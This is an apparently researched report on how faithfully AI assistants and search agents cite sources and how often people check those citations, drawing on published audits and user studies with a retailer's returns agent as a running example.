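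They acknowledge an objection to the whole design: once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The experiments are therefore better evidence that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage than that the model answered from memory.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to cite. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. When they strengthened the components involved by 20%, the model supplied over 90% of the citations it had left out, with almost no effect on the accuracy of its answers. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly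 separate processes, at least in this small model.

If so, training a model to give correct answers won't necessarily make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None had a significantly lower rate of unfaithful citations than the original model, and one had a slightly higher rate on the web-text questions. The experiment could have missed differences smaller than about 7 percentage points.

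### Removing documents one at a time

Another way to find out which documents influenced an answer is to remove them. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, generate an answer from ten documents, then generate it again ten times, leaving out a different document each time. They score each document's influence as:

influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in its citations)

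Each change ranges from 0, when the two versions match, to 1, when they have nothing in common.

Faizan and Alharthi report this test for one question, whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered yes and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. But the software labelled one of these two documents as having little influence and seven of the eight uncited documents as influential.

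This example is weak evidence that the model relied on those seven documents. The average influence score was 0.97, so even the documents labelled as having little influence must have scored above 0.6. Removing any document changed most of the wording, but that may only mean that this small 3-billion-parameter model phrases its answers inconsistently. The score also counts a change of wording even when the answer is still yes. The cut-off is normally the median score, so the software labels about half the documents influential whatever the scores are.

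The researchers skipped the removal test in their main run of 7,405 questions because it would have taken about 11 times as many model runs, so they have no overall rate of unfaithful citation. The main run did show that citing the right documents doesn't ensure a correct answer. The model scored 71.6% for matching the benchmark's evidence but answered only 53.5% of the questions correctly.

Removing one document at a time can also miss documents that influenced the answer. If two help pages give the 90-day period, the agent can still find it after the software removes either one, so neither page appears to affect the answer.

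## How often the cited source supports the answer

A user who follows a citation may find a dead link, a page about something else, or a page on the right subject that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measures how often each happens when AI agents search the web and write research reports.

### Research reports from the open web

The researchers, who work at the consultancy PwC, published their results in May 2026. They tested 14 models on a set of 130 research questions. The test had five steps:

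1. An agent searches the web and writes a report with links.
2. Software splits the report into sentences and pairs each one with its link. A link at the end of a passage also applies to the uncited sentences before it.
3. The software checks whether each linked page loads.
4. A model judges whether the page is about the same subject as the sentence.
5. A model judges whether the page supports the facts in the sentence. The citation fails if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves them uncertain.

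The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judging model's decisions by hand to calibrate the last step. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among each provider's models:

| Provider | Models | Attempts that produced a cited report | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 83–97% | 97–99% | 84–96% | 52–77% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 100% | 97–100% | 87–94% | 39–59% |
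| Google | 2 | 90–100% | 94–95% | 81–83% | 45–49% |
| Open models | 3 | 17–40% | 81–100% | 61–69% | 24–51% |

The leading providers' models nearly always linked to working pages, usually on the right subject, but a working, relevant link is little reason to believe the claim it accompanies. Almost all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its citations were relevant, but only 48% supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supporting citations, at 77%. The share for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was only 54%, so the provider is a poor guide to how well a particular model cites.

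Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search. The share of citations that supported their claims fell as the limit on tool calls rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers' explanation is that models confuse facts when they have to combine many pages. Agents that search more may also write longer reports with more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. An agent that answers a question about returns after one or two searches is closer to the top of this table than one that compiles a supplier review from dozens of documents.

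The method may understate how often sources support the claims. A model might put a link at the end of a paragraph to support only the last sentence, but the software also applies it to the earlier ones. For the relevance check, the judging model saw at most 5,000 characters of each page. If the support check had the same limit, it would have failed claims whose evidence came later on the page. The sample may also have been about 30 questions per model instead of 130, because the rates at which models produced cited reports are all multiples of one-thirtieth.

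Other researchers have found more invented links. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) mentions a study of 221,000 web addresses that found 3% to 13% were fabricated, even though the models could retrieve documents.

### Pointing to the right place in a PDF

Companies keep many of their contracts, reports and manuals as PDFs. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether 20 models could answer questions about PDFs and also point to the evidence. Their benchmark, published in May 2026, has 1,897 questions on 711 public documents in English and Chinese that average 41 pages. Models wrote the questions from templates based on real questions. The researchers discarded any question that a model could answer without the documents, so a correct answer is unlikely to come from memory.

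The model being tested receives images of the pages. It has to answer the question and give the coordinates of a box around each paragraph, table or figure that it relies on. It passes a question only if it meets two conditions:

- A judging model gives the answer at least 4 out of 5.
- The judging model gives the citations at least 4 out of 5 for relevance, or the boxes match at least 60% of the crucial evidence.

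The researchers identified the crucial evidence by hiding one element at a time and checking whether a strong model could still answer. A box matches if its overlap with the correct box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

| Model | Average answer score (out of 100) | Questions with both answer and citation right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 65.4% |
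| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0% |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 81.3 | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |

GPT-5.4 gave slightly better answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro but was much worse at showing where they came from. Qwen3.6-Plus answered almost as well as either but seldom cited the right place. The answer score includes partial credit and the other column doesn't, so the gap between the two columns isn't exactly the share of correct answers with bad citations.

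In 35% to 52% of the failures, the model gave a correct answer but cited the wrong page or the wrong element on the right page. Slightly misplaced boxes caused only 1% to 5%, and the rest were wrong answers. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers*, the Gemini 3 models found the right page in over 87% of cases, compared with just under 58% for Qwen3-VL-235B. Models did best on academic papers with tidy layouts. On newspapers and magazines, even the top models scored only about 63 on the combined measure.

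Part of the problem is that the models have to give coordinates. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, July 2026) retested six open models on 719 of the questions. Each model quoted its evidence word for word instead of giving coordinates, and a search tool located the quotation on the page. The share of correct answers without adequate evidence fell from 82–97%, depending on the model, to 39–65%. The models could often quote evidence that they couldn't locate with coordinates, but many of their quotations were still poor evidence. Further training on how to quote reduced the share of correct answers without adequate evidence to 28% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

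The test didn't include the Gemini and GPT models, so it doesn't show how much they would gain. Quotations are still the safer choice for the retailer, because a customer can read a quoted sentence more easily than she can interpret a box around half a page.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers must cite authority for what they tell a court, so legal database companies now offer AI tools that retrieve from their databases. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these tools between March and May 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters.

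The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing. Of these, 80 concerned general legal research, 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers graded the answers by hand. A separate grader, who hadn't seen their grades, gave the same grade on 85% of a sample of 48.

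The researchers put each whole answer into one of three categories. An accurate answer is correct and cites sources that support its key points. An incomplete answer either fails to address the question or gives no source for its key points. A hallucinated answer either contains a false statement or is what the researchers call "misgrounded", meaning it cites a source that doesn't support the point.

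| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | At least 17% | 175 words |

For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same questions without any documents. It hallucinated in 43% of cases, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore seems to help, but much less than the sellers suggested. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in that the links led to real documents.

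Lexis+ AI told researchers that a Missouri law made it an offence to camp on state land without permission. It cited a real case that discusses the law, but Missouri's supreme court had struck the law down in that case. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed and concerned camping would have missed the error. Westlaw's tool similarly cited a US Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had decided.

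Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not cases and statutes, which explains its many incomplete answers. When it did answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4, so using a small, carefully edited collection didn't by itself make the answers reliable.

These products have changed since 2024, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the results to current versions. A later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), covered ChatGPT and three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 questions without knowing who or what had written each answer. The specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialist tools averaged 6 points more than ChatGPT for source quality, but that score gives partial credit for relevant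 and valid sources, so it doesn't measure the share of citations that support a claim.

Vals AI also had practising lawyers answer the questions without generative AI. The lawyers scored lower than all four products on both accuracy and sources, perhaps partly because their shorter answers left out points the graders expected. The comparison warrants some caution because Vals AI discloses that it has a customer relationship with at least one participant, and it allowed sellers to withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were absent.

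Unsupported citations also reach courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that had recorded 2,203 court matters involving AI errors by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support. The tracker can't show how common such errors are, because it doesn't count filings whose citations were sound. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reported the same problem with the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools, which often cited cases for points the cases didn't support.

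### Finding the original article and choosing credible sources

Search tools did much worse in an earlier test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, reported in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. In February 2025, researchers gave eight tools excerpts from news articles and asked each tool to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, making 1,600 queries, and checked the responses by hand.

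The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Across the 200 queries to Grok 3, 154 citations led to error pages. ChatGPT identified 134 articles incorrectly but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses.

The researchers chose excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, so the task was reasonable. But it tested whether a tool could find the origin of a quotation, which most users don't ask for, and the researchers ran each query only once. Broken links were much rarer in the PwC study a year later, but the two studies used different tasks and models, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure how much the tools improved.

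A cited page can support an answer and still mislead the user if the page is unreliable. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026) therefore assessed the credibility of sources separately from whether they supported the response. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat 100 claims on five topics that attract misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited non-credible sources more often on sensitive topics.

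A company that restricts its agent to its own documents avoids unreliable websites, but outdated policies in those documents can also mislead customers.

### Why the figures differ

Depending on the audit, one could conclude that about 6% of citations are bad or that most are. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted:

| Audit | What it scores | What passes | Where the sources are | Who judges |
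|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | A sentence and its link | The page supports the facts | Open web | A model |
| Ma and colleagues | A question | The answer and the cited place are both right | PDFs supplied with the question | A model |
| Magesh and colleagues | A whole answer | The answer is correct and its sources support the key points | Legal databases and articles | People |
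| CJR | A query | The article, publisher and address are all right | Open web | People |

The agent's four-sentence answer about the broken grinder wrongly promised the money within five days. Its citations fully supported 75% of its claims, and 80% of the citations helped support a claim. Under the legal researchers' rules, the whole answer would count as hallucinated.

Longer answers are more likely to include an unsupported claim. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of lacking support, an answer with ten claims has about a 26% chance of including at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Magesh and colleagues suggest that length is one reason for Westlaw's high error rate, since its answers were the longest.

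The measured error rate depends as much on how strict the test is as on the unit it counts. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents and checked over 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as wrong only if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference. By this standard, GPT-5.1 got 6.6% wrong. They call their figures a lower bound because they didn't check whether the real cases supported the points they were cited for. A test that also required support would find far more errors.

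How often the cited source supports the answer also depends on the collection the agent searches. On the open web, pages disappear, block automated visitors or change after the agent has read them. A fixed collection avoids most of these problems, but the results for the legal tools show that its sources can still fail to support the answer. The legal questions were also hard in ways many office questions aren't, because courts overrule each other and the law varies by place.

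Newer models don't always do better. The rate of invented or mismatched cases fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 got both answer and citation right more often than GPT-5.2 on CiteVQA (59.0% against 33.7%), but its citations supported their claims less often in the web reports (47.7% against 58.8%). A model that is good at finding evidence in a supplied PDF may still misreport what it read across many web pages. All the models in these audits now have successors, which a company would have to test on its own task.

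### What to expect from a company's own documents

There is less public evidence about assistants that cite internal documents. Onweller and colleagues excluded these assistants but suggest extending their method to private collections. CiteVQA is closer to this setting because it uses long PDFs with tables and figures, but its models received the relevant documents with the question. A company's agent usually has to find the right passages first, and it can fail at that step too.

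The retailer's help pages are short, the retailer controls their addresses, and most questions need only one or two of them. Its agent's citations should therefore support its claims more often than those in the web reports, though no audit here measured this for such an agent. CiteVQA is a better guide for contracts, price tables or questions that span several documents. Even the leading model there failed on about a quarter of the questions. Narrowing the collection can improve the answers. When Ma and colleagues gave four open models the one relevant document instead of several, the models' answer scores rose by 5 to 13 points.

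A narrow collection is also more likely to lack the answer. Demir tested what models do when the answer is missing, using passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case. The models had to pick the earlier case's ruling from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct ruling with a similar one from another case, so the right choice was "none of these". Six ordinary language models picked a wrong option in 38% to 86% of those questions. Similarly, if the retailer has no page on gift cards, its agent may cite the page on gift wrapping.

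Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Accepting the best language model's answer only when a decision model agreed with it halved the number of wrong citations and kept nearly all the correct answers. The check costs little to run, but someone has to handle the cases where the two models disagree.

Automatic checking is harder when the error is subtle. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and had an agent built on GPT-5 look for them. It found 84% of all the errors but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Its F1 score of 55% means it also raised many false alarms. It needed about 15 steps per excerpt, which would be slow and expensive for every reply in a customer chat.

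The retailer can get a more useful number by auditing its own agent. It could draw 200 answers at random, pick one cited claim from each, and have someone who knows the returns policy open the link. The reviewer should record separately whether the link works, whether the page supports the claim and whether the page is current, because each problem has a different fix. The retailer should also count refused questions and uncited claims separately, because otherwise an agent could improve its score by citing only when the source is obvious.

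If the reviewer finds 10 unsupported claims among the 200, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. That is precise enough to distinguish this agent from one whose citations fail half the time, but not to detect a small change after a model update. The retailer should also add some questions that its documents can't answer, since a random sample may contain too few of them to show whether the agent reports having no source.

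## What people do with citations

A citation can raise a reader's trust in an answer, prompt her to check it, or help her judge correctly whether it is true. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly tells a customer that she can't return sale goods and links to the returns page. If the link makes her believe the answer without opening the page, the citation has raised her trust but hasn't prompted a check. If she opens the page but misses the sentence saying that sale goods can be returned, she has checked the answer and still believes it. Her judgment improves only if she reads that sentence and rejects the answer. A citation can also improve a reader's judgment by convincing her of a true answer that she had doubted.

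### Citations and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, studied trust and checking with 303 people in March 2024. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and received answers of at most three sentences. The software randomly assigned people to see no citation, one citation or five with every answer. Among those shown citations, some got web pages that a search engine had found for the text of the answer, and others got pages taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

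Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be chance.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence for this is weaker. They estimate that relevant citations added 0.39 points and that random ones added 0.27 less, which leaves a gain of about 0.13. They don't report a test of that gain across all answers. They found no significant difference in trust between answers without citations and answers whose random citations people had checked. Their analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so it probably overstates how certain all these differences are.

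The software assigned citations at random, so the experiment can show that they changed the trust people reported. But because participants chose when to check the citations, it can't show how checking affects trust. Those who checked an answer tended to trust it less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that doubt led people to check, in line with the philosopher Annette Baier's view that we monitor people less when we trust them. Participants might also have lost trust in an answer after opening a source that looked wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign some people to open the source and others not to.

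Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Participants read answers to nine set questions on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Everyone read the same text, taken from Google's AI search summaries, but it was presented differently to each of six groups. One group saw it as an AI answer without links, and another saw it as an AI answer with clickable reference links. The other four groups saw it as an ordinary search result, or as an AI answer with uncertain parts highlighted, ratings from other users, or an explanation of how AI search works. Participants rated how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and unbiased each answer was, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

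Reference links raised the trust score by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. Both effects were statistically significant but very small. The effect on trust was clear for only three of the nine questions.

Li and Aral also tested whether people noticed bad links. For seven of the questions, they replaced one link in some of the answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which could be due to chance. The margin of error allows for a fall of about 0.05, or roughly half of what the links had added. Any other links in the answer stayed intact, so the result doesn't show that people would trust an answer with only bad links. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each question, but Li and Aral found no sign that the extra time helped them notice the bad ones.

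*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment, run in June 2025, in which 5,151 US adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. People who saw source icons under the answer didn't trust it significantly more than people who saw nothing there. They couldn't click the icons, so the experiment tested only the appearance of having sources. Across all versions, participants rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones, at 3.63 against 3.78 out of 5.

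Citations seem to raise trust only slightly, if at all. Even a small rise is a problem when the answer is wrong, and how often a system cites sources is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but ranked third in accuracy, while GPT-5 ranked second in citation frequency and fifth in accuracy.

### How often people open sources

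In their experiment, Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked when a participant moved the mouse over its number, which displayed the address of the page. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. Of the people who saw citations, 42% checked at least one.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates use nine chat systems to answer set questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. They asked the students to judge each answer's accuracy but didn't mention the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references and clicking on them, at about 22% and 12% respectively. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

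Many of the answers may have been right, so high satisfaction doesn't mean the students accepted wrong ones. Twelve students are also too few to estimate rates precisely, and the systems date from mid-2025. Still, the students seldom opened the sources, even though they had just been asked to judge accuracy and so had more reason to open them than most users.

People clicked on sources more often in an experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. The 308 participants clicked on a source for about 26% of the answers that included sources, but 189 of them never clicked and 45 clicked every time they could. In a separate study by the same researchers, where participants described their thoughts aloud as they worked, the rate was 64%. People may check more when they have to explain what they are doing.

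| Study | Situation | What counted as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | People asked their own questions | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Students judged the accuracy of answers | Clicking on a reference | About 12% with ChatGPT, less with the others |
| Kim and colleagues | People answered hard factual questions | Clicking on a source | 26% of answers with sources |
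| Kim and colleagues | People thought aloud as they worked | Clicking on a source | 64% |

People's own reports of how often they check AI answers are hard to compare with these rates, because someone who checks one answer in ten could truthfully say that she checks sometimes. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly, only 39 said they never verified its responses, and only 14 said they always did.

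Published usage data exists for some public research tools. *Introducing ORKG ASK* (2025) reports 67,949 queries to a search service for scientific papers and 19,723 clicks on outside links, or about 29 clicks per 100 queries. One query can lead to several clicks, so the share of queries followed by any click may be lower. People also use these services to find papers to read, so a click may show interest in the paper rather than doubt about the answer. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) uses the click rate to assess which queries its tools handle well.

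Workplace figures are harder to find. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that more than 200 employees at the financial-data company Bloomberg used over five months. The paper reports that 90% of users kept using it and that the rate of helpful ratings was 28% higher than with an earlier version, but it doesn't report how often employees opened the sources. The retailer could collect this figure for its own agent by logging clicks on citations, with separate counts for staff and customers.

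### Whether sources improve people's judgment

To find out whether sources improve judgment, researchers have to include wrong answers and see who rejects them. Kim and colleagues gave each participant eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Some of its answers came with three links to real, relevant web pages. Participants then submitted their own answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

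The table covers the answers that Theta gave without any written explanation:

| Theta's answer | Links | Participants who answered correctly | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No | 67.2% | 4.55 |
| Right | Yes | 73.4% | 5.50 |
| Wrong | No | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Wrong | Yes | 31.8% | 5.43 |

Links reduced overreliance on Theta. When Theta was wrong, the share of people who answered correctly was 10 percentage points higher with links than without. But even with links, 68% submitted the wrong answer, and average confidence also rose. A group's judgment and confidence can therefore both increase, even though the extra confidence is misplaced for many of its members.

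Opening the links seems to help somewhat. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had clicked on a source and 24.2% if they had not. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so. Those who clicked also took about twice as long, averaging 2.1 minutes per question instead of 1.1.

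When answers had no written explanation, participants clicked on sources about as often for wrong answers (27.9%) as for right ones (28.2%). If a wrong answer looks as plausible as a right one, readers have no reason to check it more often.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the retailer's agent gives 1,000 answers with citations, and 100 of them are wrong. Readers open a source for 12% of answers, whether right or wrong, and notice the error in 70% of the wrong answers they check. These numbers are illustrative, although 12% is also roughly ChatGPT's click rate in Ouyang and Narechania's study. The number of errors caught is:

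wrong answers × share opened × share noticed = 100 × 0.12 × 0.70 = 8.4

Readers catch about 8 errors and miss about 92. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 91.6 |
| Readers notice every error in the answers they check | 12 | 88 |
| Readers open sources twice as often (24%) | 16.8 | 83.2 |
| Readers open a source for every answer | 70 | 30 |
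| The agent makes half as many errors (50) | 4.2 | 45.8 |

How many errors readers catch depends mainly on how often they open the cited sources. They never open the sources for 88 of the 100 wrong answers, so even if they checked the rest perfectly, they would catch fewer than four more errors.

But the retailer should care more about how many errors readers miss, which depends most on how many the agent makes. If the agent made half as many, readers would miss about 46. To get the same result through checking alone, readers would have to open a source for 77% of answers instead of 12%.

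The assumption that readers notice 70% of errors may be too high. If only 37% of those who checked a wrong answer rejected it, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, readers would catch about 4 errors. Some of those readers might have rejected the answer without opening a source, as 24% of the participants who didn't click did. But the retailer's questions may be easier to check, since a single sentence on a help page often answers them. Even so, a source helps only if it reveals the error, which an outdated returns page would not do.

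The same numbers help explain why people seldom check. Readers open sources for 120 answers to catch 8.4 errors, or about 14 answers for each error caught. If the agent were wrong only 1% of the time, they would have to open sources for about 143 answers to catch one error. As an agent improves, each check is less likely to find an error, and a customer with a $120 grinder may reasonably decide that checking isn't worth her time.

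### Displays that make checking easier

Showing the supporting sentence beside the claim can reduce the effort of checking it. If the agent says a refund will arrive within five days, the chat window could display the sentence "We issue refunds within five working days of receiving an item" directly below. The customer can then see, without opening a page, that the five days are working days and start when the item is received. This helps only people who read the quotation, but they could far outnumber those who now click on links.

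Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young people, who generally preferred excerpts from the source to bare links. They also preferred a panel that expands within the conversation to a separate pop-up. One said she would probably not check a source if she was in a rush.

Bloomberg's assistant makes the passage easy to find. In a month-long pilot with 55 employees, some citations had pointed to pages that didn't contain the claim, and employees found it hard to locate the relevant text in long documents. The newer version works as follows:

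1. The software searches the company's document stores.
2. A model copies out passages that bear on the question.
3. The software compares each passage with the document it supposedly came from. It calculates the share of the passage's five-word sequences that also appear in the document.
4. If more than 70% match, it keeps the passage. If fewer match, it keeps only the matching part. If none match, it looks for the passage in the other documents and corrects the link, or discards the passage if it can't find it.
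5. A model writes the answer using only the remaining passages.
6. When an employee clicks on a citation, the document opens at the highlighted text.

The extra steps add about two seconds to a wait of about ten. They prevent made-up quotations, but not accurate ones that mislead by leaving out an exception. The higher helpfulness ratings don't show that employees checked more, and Kabra and colleagues caution that other features of the system may have affected the ratings.

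Another option is to put the whole source in the same window as the answer. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict of true or false, and had to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. They could click boxes on the same screen to reveal two source documents. 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

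This is far more checking than in the studies with links, but the display may not be the main reason. The task was to check facts, and the study had no group that had to follow links. Opening the documents didn't prevent overreliance. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

Adding more links is a less promising approach. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations per answer checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. But five numbers in a row are easier to touch with the mouse by accident, and a customer who wants to verify one claim has to work out which of the five pages to open.

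The retailer can test a citation display before adopting it. It could give half of its staff testers ordinary links and the other half quoted passages, and include some answers it knows are wrong. It should count how many wrong answers and how many right answers each group rejects, because testers who distrusted everything would also reject every wrong answer. Counting only clicks would be misleading, since people who can read the passage beside the claim have less need to click.

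### Auditors and experts

Auditors use citations, as well as ordinary readers. An auditor who reviews a sample of answers opens every source cited in it as part of her job. Citations make this much faster because she doesn't have to search for the relevant page herself. They also help the retailer trace a wrong answer to its cause, such as an old policy still in the agent's knowledge sources.

Tracing matters because many errors repeat. Suppose 40 customers get the same wrong answer from one outdated passage that the current returns page contradicts, and the agent links to the current page. With the numbers in the example, each customer has an 8.4% chance of catching the error. If they check independently, the chance that at least one of them catches it is:

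1 − (1 − 0.084)⁴⁰ ≈ 97%

If a customer opens a citation and reports an error, and the retailer removes the faulty passage, her check protects everyone who asks later. For repeated errors, it is therefore less of a problem that few customers open citations, as long as the chat window makes errors easy to report. It is still a problem for errors that occur only once, such as a mistake about one customer's order.

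Experts may not check citations reliably. In a survey of researchers in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they didn't thoroughly check the references in papers they reviewed, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one. Among authors, 39 of 94 said they copied reference entries without checking them. The samples are small and the answers are self-reported, but respondents had little reason to make themselves look careless.

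A company that relies on experts to check citations should therefore assign that job to someone. The retailer could make auditing its agent's citations someone's regular task.

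## Explanations and signs of uncertainty

Few readers open an agent's sources, so it matters what else the chat window shows them. Suppose a customer asks whether she can return a kettle she bought in the sale. Besides a link, the retailer could show her:

| Display | Example |
|---|---|
| Reasons for the answer | "You can return it, because our 90-day returns period covers sale goods." |
| A record of the steps taken | "Searched the help pages for 'sale returns'. Looked up your order." |
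| A stated confidence | "I'm 80% sure that you can return it." |
| A warning | "I couldn't confirm this on our returns page, so please check before posting the kettle." |
| A refusal to answer | "I can't find a rule on sale goods. I'll pass your question to our staff." |

An agent that shows its reasons and steps may give the user something to check. A confidence level or a warning suggests how carefully the user should check the answer. An agent that refuses to answer protects the user from errors but may also withhold a correct answer.

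The model usually writes the reasons for its answer itself. Kim and colleagues point out that these reasons are arguments that the answer is correct, and don't necessarily describe how the model reached it. Software can sometimes supply the actual reason. For example, if a gateway blocks a refund, the chat window can show the rule that the gateway recorded. Software can also record the agent's steps accurately, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a process that looks reasonable can persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

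### Passages compared with written explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared retrieved passages with model-written explanations in an experiment published in March. The 162 participants, US adults recruited online, judged answers that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, such as the study's location and main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. Some errors were obvious, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada, while others were plausible, such as a made-up 35% rise in a bird's breeding success.

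The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to each of three groups:

- One group could read and search the full article.
- Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the AI's answer.
- The third saw an explanation by a model that had the article and an instruction to justify the answer. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct.

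| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

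The estimates in the last two rows come from the averages above them. If *r* is the share of right answers that people accepted and *w* is the share of wrong answers they accepted, then:

answers accepted = 0.7*r* + 0.3*w*

answers judged correctly = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*)

Solving these for each group gives the two rows. The researchers' own analysis of the wrong answers confirms that people with model-written explanations caught significantly fewer of them but were just as confident as the others.

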